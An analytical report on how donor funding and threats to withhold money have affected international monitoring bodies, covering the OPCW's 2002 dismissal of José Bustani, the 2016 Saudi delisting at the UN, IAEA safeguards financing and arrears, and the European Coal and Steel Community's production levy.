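Some governments' gifts pay for work that UN agencies already do. Finland's government still funds reproductive health projects through international bodies, but partly to curb population growth, an aim that an OECD review criticised as incompatible with a rights-based approach to aid. An agency might run a clinic in the same way whatever the donor's motives. Italy's government has increased its funding for protecting migrants by paying for camps that IOM runs in countries such as Libya, Tunisia and Lebanon.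 Such spending often comes at the expense of social protection, economic help or support for democracy.

Far-right parties have turned to their countries' own aid programmes where UN mandates rule out what they want. In office, Austria's Freedom Party wanted to make bilateral aid depend on agreements to take back migrants. Hungary under Viktor Orbán gave international bodies very little earmarked money and used its own aid programme to fight migration.

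The evidence is clearer on what these governments funded than on whether the agencies changed their policies as a result. American cuts since 2025 have been far larger than any of these shifts. But the cuts have made the agencies more dependent on the remaining donors, and some mainstream governments now also use earmarked aid to reduce migration.

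## Threats to cut money from bodies that judge states

A government that expects an international body to criticise it usually wants that body to do less, such as carry out fewer inspections, or to take its name off a list, whereas a donor that earmarks money for a clinic wants more of the work an agency already does. In 2002 the United States persuaded the members of the chemical weapons inspectorate to dismiss its director. In 2016 the UN Secretary-General took a Saudi-led military coalition off a list of forces that kill and maim children. Both officials said governments had threatened to stop paying, though the American threat was to the inspectorate's own budget and the Saudi one was to other UN programmes.

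### A director with plans for Iraq

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the treaty banning chemical weapons, which took effect in 1997. Its inspectors watch states destroy their stockpiles and visit chemical plants to check that nobody is making weapons there. Members pay dues based on the UN scale, and the American share was 22 per cent. The first Director-General was José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat. In May 2000 the members reappointed him by acclamation, a year early, for a second term due to end in May 2005.

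UN weapons inspectors had left Iraq in 1998 after a dispute with its government. Bustani wanted Iraq to join the treaty, which would have opened the country to OPCW inspectors. This was arguably part of his job, since the UN Security Council had called on Iraq to join and the OPCW's members had asked him to recruit every state. But by early 2002 the Bush administration was claiming that Iraq still had chemical weapons, and inspectors who found none would have weakened its case for war.

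John Bolton was the State Department official who ran the campaign against Bustani. His former deputy Avis Bohlen said the Iraq initiative "made Bolton decide he had to go", according to a 2005 Associated Press investigation in the Sun Journal. Bolton said in 2003 that Iraq was irrelevant to Bustani's responsibilities. Bustani also accused Bolton of pressing him to overlook the results of some inspections in the United States and to hire particular Americans. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports a different American explanation from an unnamed official, who said the last straw was Bustani's attempt to remove his Australian deputy, John Gee.

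In public, the United States accused Bustani of mismanagement. It circulated about 30 complaints, including poor financial control, low staff morale and inappropriate initiatives on Iraq and terrorism. The OPCW did have financial problems. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that the OPCW had never based its budgets on accurate forecasts and had not fully carried out improvements its own auditors had recommended since 1998. The OPCW completed only 200 of the 293 inspections it had planned for 2001. But the American auditors could not assess its wider management, because OPCW and State Department officials limited their access.

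Bustani replied at length in the OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional Agenda* (2002). He pointed out that the OPCW's chief financial officers had all been Americans nominated by their government, and that no auditor had reported financial impropriety. He blamed the cuts in inspections on members that paid late and kept the budget too small. By his account, the United States had blocked extra money in 2001 and still owed €1.6 million.

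Both sides were probably partly right. The OPCW forecast its income badly, and the United States, its largest payer, made the shortage worse. A state that pays the largest share can hold down the budget and then blame the director for inspections that do not happen. Douglas Scott, who led a Canadian group that studied disarmament treaties, traced about a quarter of the American complaints to the inadequate budget. Trevor Findlay, the head of VERTIC, a London research centre on treaty verification, called the American campaign "ham fisted" but also thought the OPCW's management and openness left "a lot to be desired". Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) reports both men's views.

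### Two votes under different rules

In January 2002 the United States asked Brazil to recall Bustani. Brazil replied that he was an international official and that it had no say in the matter. On 28 February the United States asked Bustani to resign, and he refused. In March the United States proposed a motion of no confidence in the OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 members. When the motion failed, it called a special session of the Conference, in which every member state has a seat. The Conference dismissed him on 22 April.

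| | Executive Council, March 2002 | Conference, April 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| For removing Bustani | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstaining | 18 | 43 |
| Votes needed | 28 (two-thirds of all members) | 37 (two-thirds of the votes for and against) |

An abstention in the Council had the same effect as a vote against the motion. In the Conference it made the motion easier to pass, as Bustani warned foreign ministers in a letter beforehand. The rules decided both outcomes, since the Council's 17 votes to 5 would have been enough under the Conference's rule. The Conference would have needed 97 of its 145 members to dismiss him under the Council's rule, about twice as many as voted to do so.

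Some members could not vote. Like Article 19 of the UN Charter, the chemical weapons treaty suspends the vote of a state that owes two full years' dues. The OPCW's *States Parties in Arrears in the Payment of Their Financial Contributions* (2002) lists 30 such states on the day of the vote, many of which owed very little. Nicaragua could have recovered its vote for €88. According to the attendance list in the OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002), 12 of the 30 were at the meeting. Together they could have recovered their votes for about €355,000. The United States owed more than four times that amount but kept its vote, because two years of its dues came to about €24 million.

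The Associated Press counted 15 states without voting rights at the meeting, but its figure seems to include three that were not on the arrears list and did not vote. Even if all 12 states on the list had opposed the motion, it would still have passed with 72 per cent. To defeat it, 18 of the 43 abstaining states would have had to vote against it.

Several states reportedly paid their arrears in the days or hours before the vote. Brazilian newspapers alleged that the United States had agreed to pay some states' dues in return for their support, but the State Department denied this.

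### How much was money and how much diplomacy?

Bustani told foreign ministers that the United States was threatening not to pay its dues unless he left. An OPCW official told Brugger that the threats were implicit. The American share was €12 million for 2002, and half had already arrived, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002). Withholding the rest would have cost the OPCW €6 million that year. Other members could have made up the loss by paying about 14 per cent more, or roughly €77,000 for a state that paid 1 per cent of the dues. Bustani asked them whether the OPCW's independence was "this cheap".

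The members had reason to fear a larger loss. The United States could have kept withholding 22 per cent of the dues in later years, and the OPCW had already cut about a third of its planned inspections for lack of money. The United States also held one of the world's two largest declared stockpiles of chemical weapons, so the OPCW needed its cooperation as well as its dues.

But fear for the budget does not explain the votes in favour very well, because a shortage of money would have affected every member, and the vote largely followed political alliances. Most European governments voted with the United States, as did Japan, South Korea, Australia and Canada. Russia, China, Cuba, Iran, Belarus, Brazil and Mexico opposed the motion. Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea had joined the American effort while it was still private, and Germany and Japan were among the members best able to replace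 the missing money. The British government said in a parliamentary answer in Hansard (2002) that it had voted for removal because Bustani had lost the confidence of many Council members. A government that had given way to a threat would be unlikely to admit it, but Britain was also a close American ally with its own reasons to agree.

Money better explains the abstentions. Most of the 43 abstaining states were developing countries, and Bustani had argued for more spending on programmes that helped them. A government that liked him but feared for the OPCW's future could abstain without openly taking either side, and under the Conference's rules an abstention was all the United States needed from it. Money may not explain every abstention, since some governments may have found both sides unconvincing or wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington.

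 Alliances probably supplied most of the 48 votes, while worry about money helped to keep the opposition down to seven.

The pressure may also have affected Bustani before the vote. The American delegation told the session that on 5 April he had privately offered to appoint an American as his deputy, while publicly refusing special treatment for large contributors. The United States turned the offer down. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, published the delegation's statement.

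After the dismissal, the State Department provided an extra $2 million, partly to restore inspections. It put the money in a trust fund for activities that the United States had agreed to, which gave it more say over this money than over its dues. In July 2002 the members appointed Rogelio Pfirter, an Argentine diplomat, to replace Bustani.

### What the tribunal decided

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The OPCW argued that he was not a staff member and that his dismissal was a political decision, so the Tribunal had no power to review it. In July 2003 the Tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232*. It held that because the treaty forbids the Director-General, like other staff, to take instructions from any government, he was an international civil servant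 with the same right to a hearing. It also held that ending his appointment early was an administrative decision, even if the motives were political and the OPCW's highest body had made it.

The Tribunal found that the Conference had met properly but had given "extremely vague" reasons for dismissing Bustani, citing little more than a lack of confidence. A fixed term helps to protect the head of an organisation from political pressure, but not if the members can end it whenever they like. The Tribunal accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after the accused had been able to present a defence to an independent and impartial body, and Bustani had no such opportunity.

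The judgment set aside the dismissal and awarded Bustani his lost salary up to May 2005, minus what the OPCW had paid him when he left, and €50,000 of the €1 million he had sought in moral damages. He had not asked for his job back, so Pfirter remained in office. The OPCW had to pay the award, so the cost fell on all its members, including those that had voted to keep Bustani.

Bustani also argued that the Conference had acted under an American threat to withhold money. The Tribunal noted this claim but did not rule on it, because it had already found the dismissal unlawful. Its judgment therefore gives directors a legal defence against early dismissal but does not limit what funders may threaten. It also does not stop members from refusing a director a second term or cutting the budget until the director resigns.

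### When the inspected state pays

Besides collecting dues, the OPCW bills some of the states it inspects. Under the OPCW's *Article IV*, a state that holds chemical weapons must pay to destroy them and, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise, must also pay for the inspectors who check their storage and destruction. A similar rule covers factories that made the weapons. These rules spare countries that never had chemical weapons from paying to inspect those that did.

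According to the GAO, the OPCW budgeted for about $23.5 million in such payments from 1997 to 2001. It billed only $15.1 million and had received $12.1 million by the end of 2001. The first payments were especially slow. By the end of 1998, the OPCW had collected about 4 per cent of the $5.9 million it had billed.

The forecasts were too high because they relied on states' own plans for destroying their weapons, which overstated the work by 30 per cent or more. If a destruction plant opened late, the OPCW had no inspections to bill for but still had to pay its inspectors. Bustani blamed the deficit in 2000 on one state's delay. When payments arrived after the end of a year, the OPCW could not spend them on that year's work and had to return them to members as a surplus, much as the UN did under its old credit rule.

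The shortages mainly affected inspections of commercial chemical plants, which the OPCW funds from members' dues and cut first when money ran short. In 2001 it carried out 75 of the 132 it had planned. By June 2002 the states with weapons facilities owed more than $2 million for inspections over the previous two years, including $1.4 million from the United States. American officials said that they and the Russians had struggled to find the money in their national budgets, and the OPCW's bills were often late and sometimes wrong. These are ordinary explanations, but a state that wanted fewer inspections could have achieved the same result by deliberately paying late.

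The rule still gives the inspected state less influence than a voluntary contribution would, because the treaty creates the debt and the state cannot choose what the money pays for. Its main weakness is the timing of payment, which an advance deposit would largely fix. In 2002 the United States was considering paying inspectors' salaries in advance, and the OPCW began to reduce its income forecasts by 30 per cent and send its bills sooner. In its decision on the 2026–27 budget, the OPCW (2025) acknowledges that late payment of ordinary dues still harms its operations.

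The rule matters again because of Syria. The United States destroyed the last of the declared stockpiles in 2023, but inspectors have since found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets left from Bashar al-Assad's rule, as Newsday reported in 2026. The Executive Council had already decided in October 2025 to speed up the destruction of any remnants on site, according to OPCW (2026). Other governments are helping to pay for the OPCW's work in Syria. CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents* lists gifts in early 2026 of €200,000 from Switzerland and €100,000 from Greece. A state coming out of a long civil war may be unable to pay for its own inspection, so such a rule needs another source of money.

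### Saudi Arabia and the list of 2016

Each year the UN Secretary-General reports on children in armed conflict and lists the forces that commit grave violations against them. The report published on 2 June 2016 listed the Saudi-led coalition fighting in Yemen. It held the coalition responsible for killing 510 children and wounding 667 in 2015, according to Amnesty International's *Shameful pandering to Saudi Arabia-led coalition over children killed in Yemen conflict*. That was 60 per cent of the child casualties the UN recorded in Yemen that year.

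On 6 June Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon removed the coalition from the list until the UN and the coalition had reviewed the findings together. Amnesty International said that the UN had never before removed a state after listing it. Three days later Ban told reporters that he had removed the coalition because governments might otherwise stop funding many UN programmes, and that millions of other children could then "suffer grievously". He named the Palestinian territories, South Sudan, Syria and Yemen among the places at risk.

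The Saudi ambassador denied making any threat and called the removal final. But diplomats told Reuters that Saudi Arabia had threatened to cut its funding, according to The Wire. Ban had some reason to stress the threat, since human rights groups were accusing him of damaging the UN's credibility. The explanation also embarrassed him, though, because it meant admitting he had given in. Daugirdas notes that Ban was in his last year in office and would not need Saudi help for much longer. A Secretary-General hoping for another term might have made the same decision and kept quiet about the reason.

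The threat changed less than Saudi Arabia wanted. The United Nations' *Content of report on conflict-affected children 'will not change,' asserts Ban* (2016) records Ban saying that he stood by the report and that its content would not change. The casualty figures therefore remained public, and Ban only removed the coalition from the list. In 2017 his successor, António Guterres, listed the coalition again, though in a new section for forces that had taken steps to protect children. He removed it in 2020.

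A secure budget for the staff who compile the list would not have prevented this, because the money at risk was for relief work elsewhere. Even if assessed contributions covered the full cost of the monitoring, a listed government that gave far more to other UN programmes could threaten to withhold that money, and the Secretary-General is responsible for both. To protect the list from such a threat, the UN would have to give the final decision to someone who does not also have to raise money for refugees and food aid. Even then, the government could carry out its threat, and the people who depended on that aid would suffer.

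### Work that judges states

Daugirdas argues that setting standards and judging how states behave are especially vulnerable when an organisation relies on voluntary contributions. Staff who judge states may hold back criticism to avoid losing money, as she suggests may have happened at WHO.

She considers the risk greatest where there are few donors, and her clearest example is the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism. In 2020, Qatar and Saudi Arabia supplied more than 80 per cent of its budget. The UN's regular budget paid for only eight of its more than 150 staff. Critics suggested that this was partly why the office showed little interest in human rights violations by states in the name of fighting terrorism. The office might have been cautious anyway, because it needs governments to cooperate with its training and advice, and the UN has other bodies for investigating abuses.

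The UN human rights office also relies on voluntary money, which made up 63 per cent of its $179 million budget in 2019. Yet it often criticises governments, including some that fund it. In 2018 it condemned the American policy on migrant families at the southern border, and the American ambassador attacked the office in return. It has also criticised France when other UN officials avoided doing so.

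The human rights office often criticises its donors, which is good evidence that voluntary funding does not always silence a monitor. Public criticism is an essential part of the High Commissioner's job, so silence would be a visible failure, whereas the counter-terrorism office can do most of its work without criticising anyone. The human rights office also has many donors, so it can more easily risk offending one. However, its criticism of donors does not show that it treats them the same as other governments. Testing that would require comparing its statements about donors and non-donors that had committed similar abuses.

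The cases from 2002 and 2016 also suggest that Daugirdas's focus on a monitor's voluntary income is too narrow. In 2002, the OPCW depended mainly on assessed contributions, and the United States could still threaten to withhold them. The Saudi threat in 2016 involved voluntary contributions, but these did not pay for the monitoring. Funding a monitor through assessed contributions would reduce individual donors' influence over its daily work, but would not have removed the pressure in either case.

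She proposes that organisations adopt formal rules on which conditions they will accept from donor states, starting by publishing their current practices. Staff now rely mostly on unwritten habits, which are easy to lose. A UN inspection report she cites found that about 45 per cent of people working in the UN system did not have regular staff contracts, and many stayed for only a few years. Someone on a short contract has less time to learn why a gift is risky and less reason to refuse it.

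Senior officials face a similar problem. Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein, then High Commissioner for Human Rights, announced in 2017 that he would not seek a second term, because doing so might mean "bending a knee in supplication" to governments and softening his criticism of them. A single, non-renewable term would remove the pressure to win reappointment. But as Daugirdas points out, a High Commissioner also has to ask governments for money every year, which creates the same pressure to soften criticism.

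## How the nuclear inspectorate is paid for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons are not using nuclear material to make them. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" are often modelled on it. Like the chemical weapons inspectorate, it is funded mainly by assessed contributions, but it doesn't bill the states it inspects. Instead, all members pay for inspections through a common budget. That budget also supports the Agency's other main job, helping countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power. Members have argued for decades about the balance between the two jobs.

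### What members must pay for

Article XIV of the IAEA's 1950s statute divides the Agency's spending into two classes. "Administrative expenses" include most staff, meetings and safeguards, the Agency's term for its inspections, cameras, seals and checks on states' records. Members must pay for these through assessed contributions. The other class covers materials, equipment and services that the Agency supplies to particular members. The drafters expected the Agency to become a supplier of nuclear fuel and to pay for this class through charges and voluntary contributions. It never supplied much fuel, so charges have brought in little.

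Most help for developing countries, such as equipment for a cancer clinic, comes from a voluntary Technical Cooperation Fund. Members agree on a yearly target and the Agency tells each state its share, but no state is legally bound to pay. Developing countries have long complained that the law guarantees money for inspections, while the help that attracted many of them to the Agency depends on voluntary contributions.

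Donors may give money for other purposes, including inspections. Under the IAEA's financial rules, the Director General may accept unrestricted gifts from governments, other international bodies and private sources. Gifts for a stated purpose must meet further conditions.

The Director General drafts the budget, and the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, submits it to the General Conference of all members. The Conference can approve it or send it back. The Board needs a two-thirds majority to set the total, so 12 governors can block a budget if all 35 vote. In practice, the Board tries to agree by consensus, which gives even smaller groups some power to delay the budget.

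### Who pays for inspections

The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) proposed total dues of about €439 million for 2026. Inspections account for €172 million of this, or 39 per cent.

The Agency derives each state's base rate from the UN scale. The largest payer, the United States, has a base rate of 25 per cent, because the Agency did not follow suit when the UN cut its maximum to 22 per cent. Because the United States pays more than it would under the UN scale, most other members pay about 4 per cent less. China's UN share of 20.004 per cent, for example, becomes a base rate of about 19.2 per cent. At its base rate, the United States owes about €110 million for 2026.

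Members share the cost of inspections a little differently. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. Much of that material was in a few industrial countries, including West Germany, Japan and Canada. Poorer states, many of which had no reactor, objected to paying for the rapid growth in inspections of other countries' power stations. In 1971 members agreed to spare them most of the increase, and richer states paid the difference.

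In 2003 the General Conference decided to phase this relief out. It put the shielded states into four groups, three of which reached their full base rates in 2012, 2019 and 2024. The last group now pays 88 per cent of its base rate towards inspections. A state in that group with a base rate of 0.1 per cent owes about €152,000 for inspections in 2026, instead of €172,000. The group's 25-year transition should end in 2032 if it began when the second and third groups' transitions did. Until then, 32 richer states make up the difference.

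Under this arrangement, what a state pays does not depend on how often inspectors visit it. Iran owes well under 1 per cent of the Agency's dues but has taken up a far larger share of its inspection effort. A state in that position cannot stop visits by refusing to pay for them, whereas a state with chemical weapons could try to do so at the OPCW. However, the inspectors still depend on the large payers, which may want more or fewer inspections for their own reasons.

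### Inspections against technical help

From the 1980s the main Western contributors insisted on "zero real growth", which meant the budget could rise only with inflation. In *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, published in The Korea Times, John Carlson and John Tilemann, two Australian specialists in nuclear non-proliferation, trace the policy to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of these contributors. The group applied it across the UN system with little regard for what each body did. It later moved to "zero nominal growth", which did not let the budget rise even with inflation.

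When the total budget is fixed, more money for one job means less for the other. On the 2026 figures, raising the inspection budget by 10 per cent without raising total dues would cut everything else by €17 million, or about 6.5 per cent. Developing countries have enough seats on the Board to block such a cut, and have usually wanted more technical help in return for more inspections. The large contributors also have enough seats to stop the whole budget from growing. Because each side could block money for the other's priorities, the easiest compromise for nearly two decades was not to increase funding for either by much.

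The policy stayed in place even as members gave the Agency's inspectors a harder job, and dues did not rise to match. After the Gulf War of 1991, the inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had been visiting. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that lets inspectors visit places a state has not declared as nuclear sites and requires the state to report much more about its nuclear activities.

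Member states broke the deadlock in 2003 with a package. The Agency's budget would rise by roughly a tenth in real terms, phased in over several years, with most of the increase going to inspections. Developing countries got a higher target for the technical fund, and richer states got agreement to phase out shielding. The Bush administration, which had forced out the head of the OPCW a year earlier, supported the increase. American governments have often been willing to pay more for nuclear inspections even while trying to shrink other international bodies.

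In 2008 a commission led by Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, recommended roughly doubling the Agency's budget by 2020, but the budget came nowhere near that. Between 2010 and 2020, the amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by about a quarter, and the number of states with an Additional Protocol in force rose from just over 100 to about 135. The regular budget for inspections rose by about a fifth in euros, but inflation accounted for nearly all of that increase.

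These figures somewhat exaggerate the strain. A storage site with twice as much spent fuel does not need twice as many visits, and the Agency has saved inspectors' time by using remote cameras and by visiting less often where it knows more about a state's nuclear activities. Tight budgets probably encouraged some of this. But each further saving is harder to find, and the EU (2026) told the Board in June that the Agency was already looking to save on staff benefits to cope with a zero nominal growth budget. If prices rise by 3 per cent in a year, a budget held at €439 million loses about €13 million in purchasing power.

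### Gifts for inspections

Some of the governments that kept dues low paid separately for the programmes they considered vital. Carlson and Tilemann say this increased the Agency's reliance on voluntary money, and name the United States as a long-standing major donor and China as a newer one. The United States has given roughly $95 million a year in voluntary contributions across all the Agency's work. Governments also support inspections by lending experts, developing equipment and analysing samples in their own laboratories.

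Unlike higher dues, gifts let a large donor add money for the inspections it wants without having to offer developing countries anything in exchange. Carlson and Tilemann warn that gifts can upset the balance of interests among members and give donors too much influence over the Agency's priorities. They do not claim that donors have bought particular findings.

Iran was the most closely watched case. In November 2013 it agreed to limit its nuclear work while it negotiated a longer deal with six powers. Monitoring those limits required far more frequent visits, and in January 2014 the Agency asked members for about €5.5 million to pay for the first six months. *Pound Foolish*, a news digest from the American arms control foundation Ploughshares, noted that several states had promised support during the interim deal. The later deal, concluded in July 2015, capped Iran's uranium enrichment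 and stockpile in return for sanctions relief. The Agency estimated that monitoring this deal would cost an extra €9.2 million a year.

At first, donations paid for all of the extra monitoring in the country that donors cared about most. Member states then moved about half of the cost into the regular budget, but by 2020 donors, including the United States, Canada, Japan and several European governments, still had to provide about €4.4 million a year. This was only about 3 per cent of the regular inspection budget, but it paid for a large part of the extra monitoring. If the donors had stopped giving, the Agency would have had to cut inspections elsewhere or ask the Board for more money.

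Nobody has publicly shown that these gifts changed what inspectors reported. The Agency began reporting in early 2016 that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits, and continued to report this for more than a year after President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. The American government had called the deal a disaster and would have welcomed evidence that Iran was cheating. In July 2019 the Agency reported that Iran had exceeded the limit on its enriched uranium stockpile, as Iran had already announced.

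This is useful evidence against American control but weaker evidence against donor influence in general. European governments also paid for the monitoring and wanted the deal to survive, so favourable reports suited them too. Inspectors had little room to slant the results, since most of the limits were numbers, such as 300 kilograms of enriched uranium or 5,060 centrifuges. Donors' preferences could more easily have affected where the Agency looked than what it found.

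### Threats and late payment

The United States has withheld its dues to press the Agency at least once, in a dispute over Israel's membership rather than an inspection. In 1982, a year after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the General Conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended payments and took no part in the Agency's work for several months. It returned in 1983 after the Agency confirmed that Israel was still a full member.

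Later threats were weaker. When the first Trump administration was preparing deep cuts to foreign spending, Wolfsthal and Holgate (2017) warned in *Cutting Funding to the IAEA Is a Horrible Idea* that a cut would damage American security. But the White House proposed no reduction for the Agency, even though it wanted large cuts elsewhere in the State Department's budget, according to ExchangeMonitor's *No Reductions in Trump Budget to U.S. Funding for IAEA, CTBTO* (2017).

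American funding was less predictable at the start of the second Trump administration. *Trump freeze on aid to nuclear inspectors undercuts his Iran policy*, a news report from March 2025, described pauses in American support for nuclear security work, some of which officials soon reversed. According to CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?*, the administration nevertheless said in its 2026 budget request that it would keep funding the Agency. PISM's *The US's tougher stance on multilateral formats*, an analysis from a Polish research institute, attributes this exception to the influence the Agency gives Washington over hostile states such as Iran.

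The exception may be weakening. In October 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker 2026) reported that two leading agencies were affected, presumably the IAEA and the OPCW, although the State Department had said that both advanced American security. A month later, the OPCW was missing a quarter of its budget, largely because of unpaid American dues, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch 2026).

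Late payment has so far caused the IAEA more trouble than open threats have. In September 2023 Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board that members owed more than €200 million and that within a month he might be unable to pay salaries. World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* reports that 44 per cent of members were in arrears, including major donors, and that Grossi could recall only one similar crisis, in 1995. He thanked the American ambassador for allowing the Agency to use some money "in a creative way" to get through the month. A large contributor that is late with its legal dues can therefore be thanked for relaxing the terms on other money.

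By November 2025 the Agency was short of cash again, and the EU (2025) pointed out that all its members had paid in full. At the end of the year €124.2 million in dues was outstanding, nearly a third of the amount due for 2025. The EU (2026) called the increase in unpaid dues unprecedented. Grossi gave a higher figure in 2023, but his was from September, when many states had yet to pay that year's bill, and debt that remains at the end of December is more serious.

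The 2025 shortage seems to have stopped little planned work. The Agency used 99.8 per cent of its regular budget, slightly more than in 2024, and its auditor approved the accounts without reservations. Its finances then worsened. In June 2026 Grossi warned that the Agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, and more than half of its members, including some with the largest bills, had not paid. The Board still met in September, so the Agency had found enough money to keep going, though Carlson and Tilemann described the crisis as unresolved.

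The United States and China together owe about 45 per cent of the dues, and Carlson and Tilemann say that both have become increasingly late in paying. They call this "bullying behaviour" that could influence the Agency's programmes. That may be too strong, because neither government seems to have publicly tied its payment to a demand on the inspectors. Some of the American lateness also dates from payment delays that began under Reagan. But Grossi has to plan inspections without knowing when nearly half the dues will arrive, and he has a reason not to annoy either government while he waits.

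Under the IAEA's statute, as under the UN Charter, a member loses its vote once its arrears reach two years' contributions. For the United States, that is about €220 million, far more than all members together owed at the end of 2025. Carlson and Tilemann credit the rule with deterring long defaults, but it cannot make members pay on time.

### Iraq, and a director who kept his job

The best evidence that the Agency will contradict its largest payer, the United States, is that it undermined the American case for invading Iraq. On 7 March 2003, shortly before the invasion, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He added that documents the United States had given the Agency about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic.

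The United States later tried to prevent ElBaradei from getting a third term. John Bolton, who had led the campaign against José Bustani at the OPCW, was closely involved, and American officials reportedly listened to ElBaradei's telephone calls to find material to use against him. Few other governments supported the effort. The Board reappointed him in 2005, and the United States kept paying its dues.

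ElBaradei kept his job and Bustani lost his, but assessed funding does not explain the difference, since both agencies relied mainly on dues and the American share was larger at the IAEA. Timing helped ElBaradei. By 2005 the invasion had shown that he was right about Iraq, and governments that had abstained on Bustani in 2002 had less reason to defer to Washington. The IAEA was also older and better known, and several governments wanted its help with Iran. An inspector's independence from a large contributor seems to depend heavily on whether other members will back him.

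Members can also influence the Agency by choosing its head. According to an American diplomatic cable from 2009 that leaked a year later, Yukiya Amano, who was about to succeed ElBaradei, told the American ambassador that he agreed with the United States on every key strategic decision, including how to handle Iran. Diplomats write such cables partly to report their own successes, and Amano may have been telling a large contributor what it wanted to hear. But if the cable is accurate, the United States got a sympathetic director through an election, without having to threaten the budget.

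### Access and intelligence

Inspectors can report only on places they can enter, and they often have to be told where to look. In 2018 Israel took a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and its prime minister publicly named a site at Turquzabad. Iran was then applying the Additional Protocol, which allowed inspectors to ask for access to undeclared places. Inspectors visited Turquzabad and two other locations in 2019 and 2020 and found man-made uranium particles at all three, as the IAEA's Director General told the Board in June 2025.

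The particles came from the Agency's own samples, so the finding did not depend on trusting Israel. The inspectors also checked the Niger documents that the United States gave them, and rejected them as forgeries. Checking is a good protection against false intelligence, but it does not stop a government from sharing what it knows about an enemy and withholding what it knows about an ally. Even if every resulting finding is true, the Agency's list of violators will still lean towards the enemies of states with good intelligence services. A larger share of assessed funding would not correct this, though it could pay for more satellite images and analysts.

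Politics also enters after the inspectors report, because the governments on the Board decide whether a state is in non-compliance. In 2004 the Agency found that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but did not formally find South Korea in non-compliance or refer it to the Security Council. A year later it found Iran in non-compliance. The cases deserved different treatment, since Iran's secret work was much larger and had lasted much longer, and South Korea cooperated. But South Korea was also an American ally.

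Lack of access has done far more damage to inspections in Iran than lack of money. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the inspectors left. By November they had returned to many undamaged facilities, according to IAEA (2025), though Iran still kept them out of the bombed ones. In February 2026 renewed war stopped all inspections in the country. Grossi told the Board in June 2026 that inspectors had been able to return only to the Bushehr power station (IAEA 2026). They had been unable to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for almost a year.

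Even if every member had paid on time, the inspectors would still have been unable to see that uranium. Without needing to use the budget, the Agency's largest contributor had helped to cut off their access by military force, and Iran, one of its small contributors, was refusing to restore it.

The argument over the Agency's reports has also had little to do with who pays. In June 2026 Russia joined Iran and China in disputing the legal basis of Grossi's report on Iran (Ulyanov, 2026, *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*). The EU (2026) called the Agency's work professional, independent and impartial. On 9 September the Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). At the same meeting, Iran repeated its objections to the Director General's report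 (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). China, the second-largest contributor, had opposed the Agency's reporting on Iran since at least June and was late with its dues, but that did not prevent the referral.

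## Bodies with income of their own: a coal and steel levy, patent fees and seabed charges

The chemical and nuclear inspectorates must wait each year for governments to pay. A body that can charge companies directly avoids this problem, though Baumann and Haug note that income from sources other than member states remains marginal across the UN system. The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union, taxed the firms it regulated. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency in Geneva, gets most of its income from patent applicants' fees. The International Seabed Authority, which controls mining in the deep ocean, expects to be funded by royalties eventually, but states still provide most of its money.

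### A tax on coal and steel

In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty that put their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. Its nine members could not take instructions from any government. Article 49 of the treaty allowed the High Authority to raise money through levies on coal and steel production and through borrowing, and to accept grants (English text published by CVCE, a research centre in Luxembourg, 1997).

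Article 50 allowed the levy to fund only administration, research, help for workers who lost their jobs, and losses on the High Authority's loans. It also capped the rate at 1 per cent of a product's average value unless two-thirds of the Council, in which each government had a seat, agreed to a higher one. The High Authority set the rate itself below that ceiling. It had to consult the Council about how to assess and collect the levy but did not need the Council's consent.

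Governments had little say over the administrative budget either. The presidents of the High Authority, the Court, the parliamentary Assembly and the Council approved it as a committee, and only the Council's president represented governments. Once the committee had adopted the budget, the High Authority had to collect the money.

Firms paid the Community directly. Maufort explains in *The resources of the ECSC* that they had to attach statements justifying the amount, which officials could check. A firm that paid late faced a surcharge of up to 5 per cent for each quarter of delay, and one that knowingly gave false information could be fined up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover.

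Suppose a steelworks makes 500,000 tonnes in a year, and the average value of its product is 100 a tonne. The levy applies to 50 million, whatever price the firm received. The firm owes 500,000 at the 1 per cent ceiling, or 155,000 at 0.31 per cent, the rate in 1980. If it pays the 155,000 two quarters late, the surcharge can add 10 per cent, or 15,500. That is equivalent to about 20 per cent a year, more than a bank would normally charge. Unlike states that owe dues to the UN, firms therefore had no reason to use late payment as a cheap loan.

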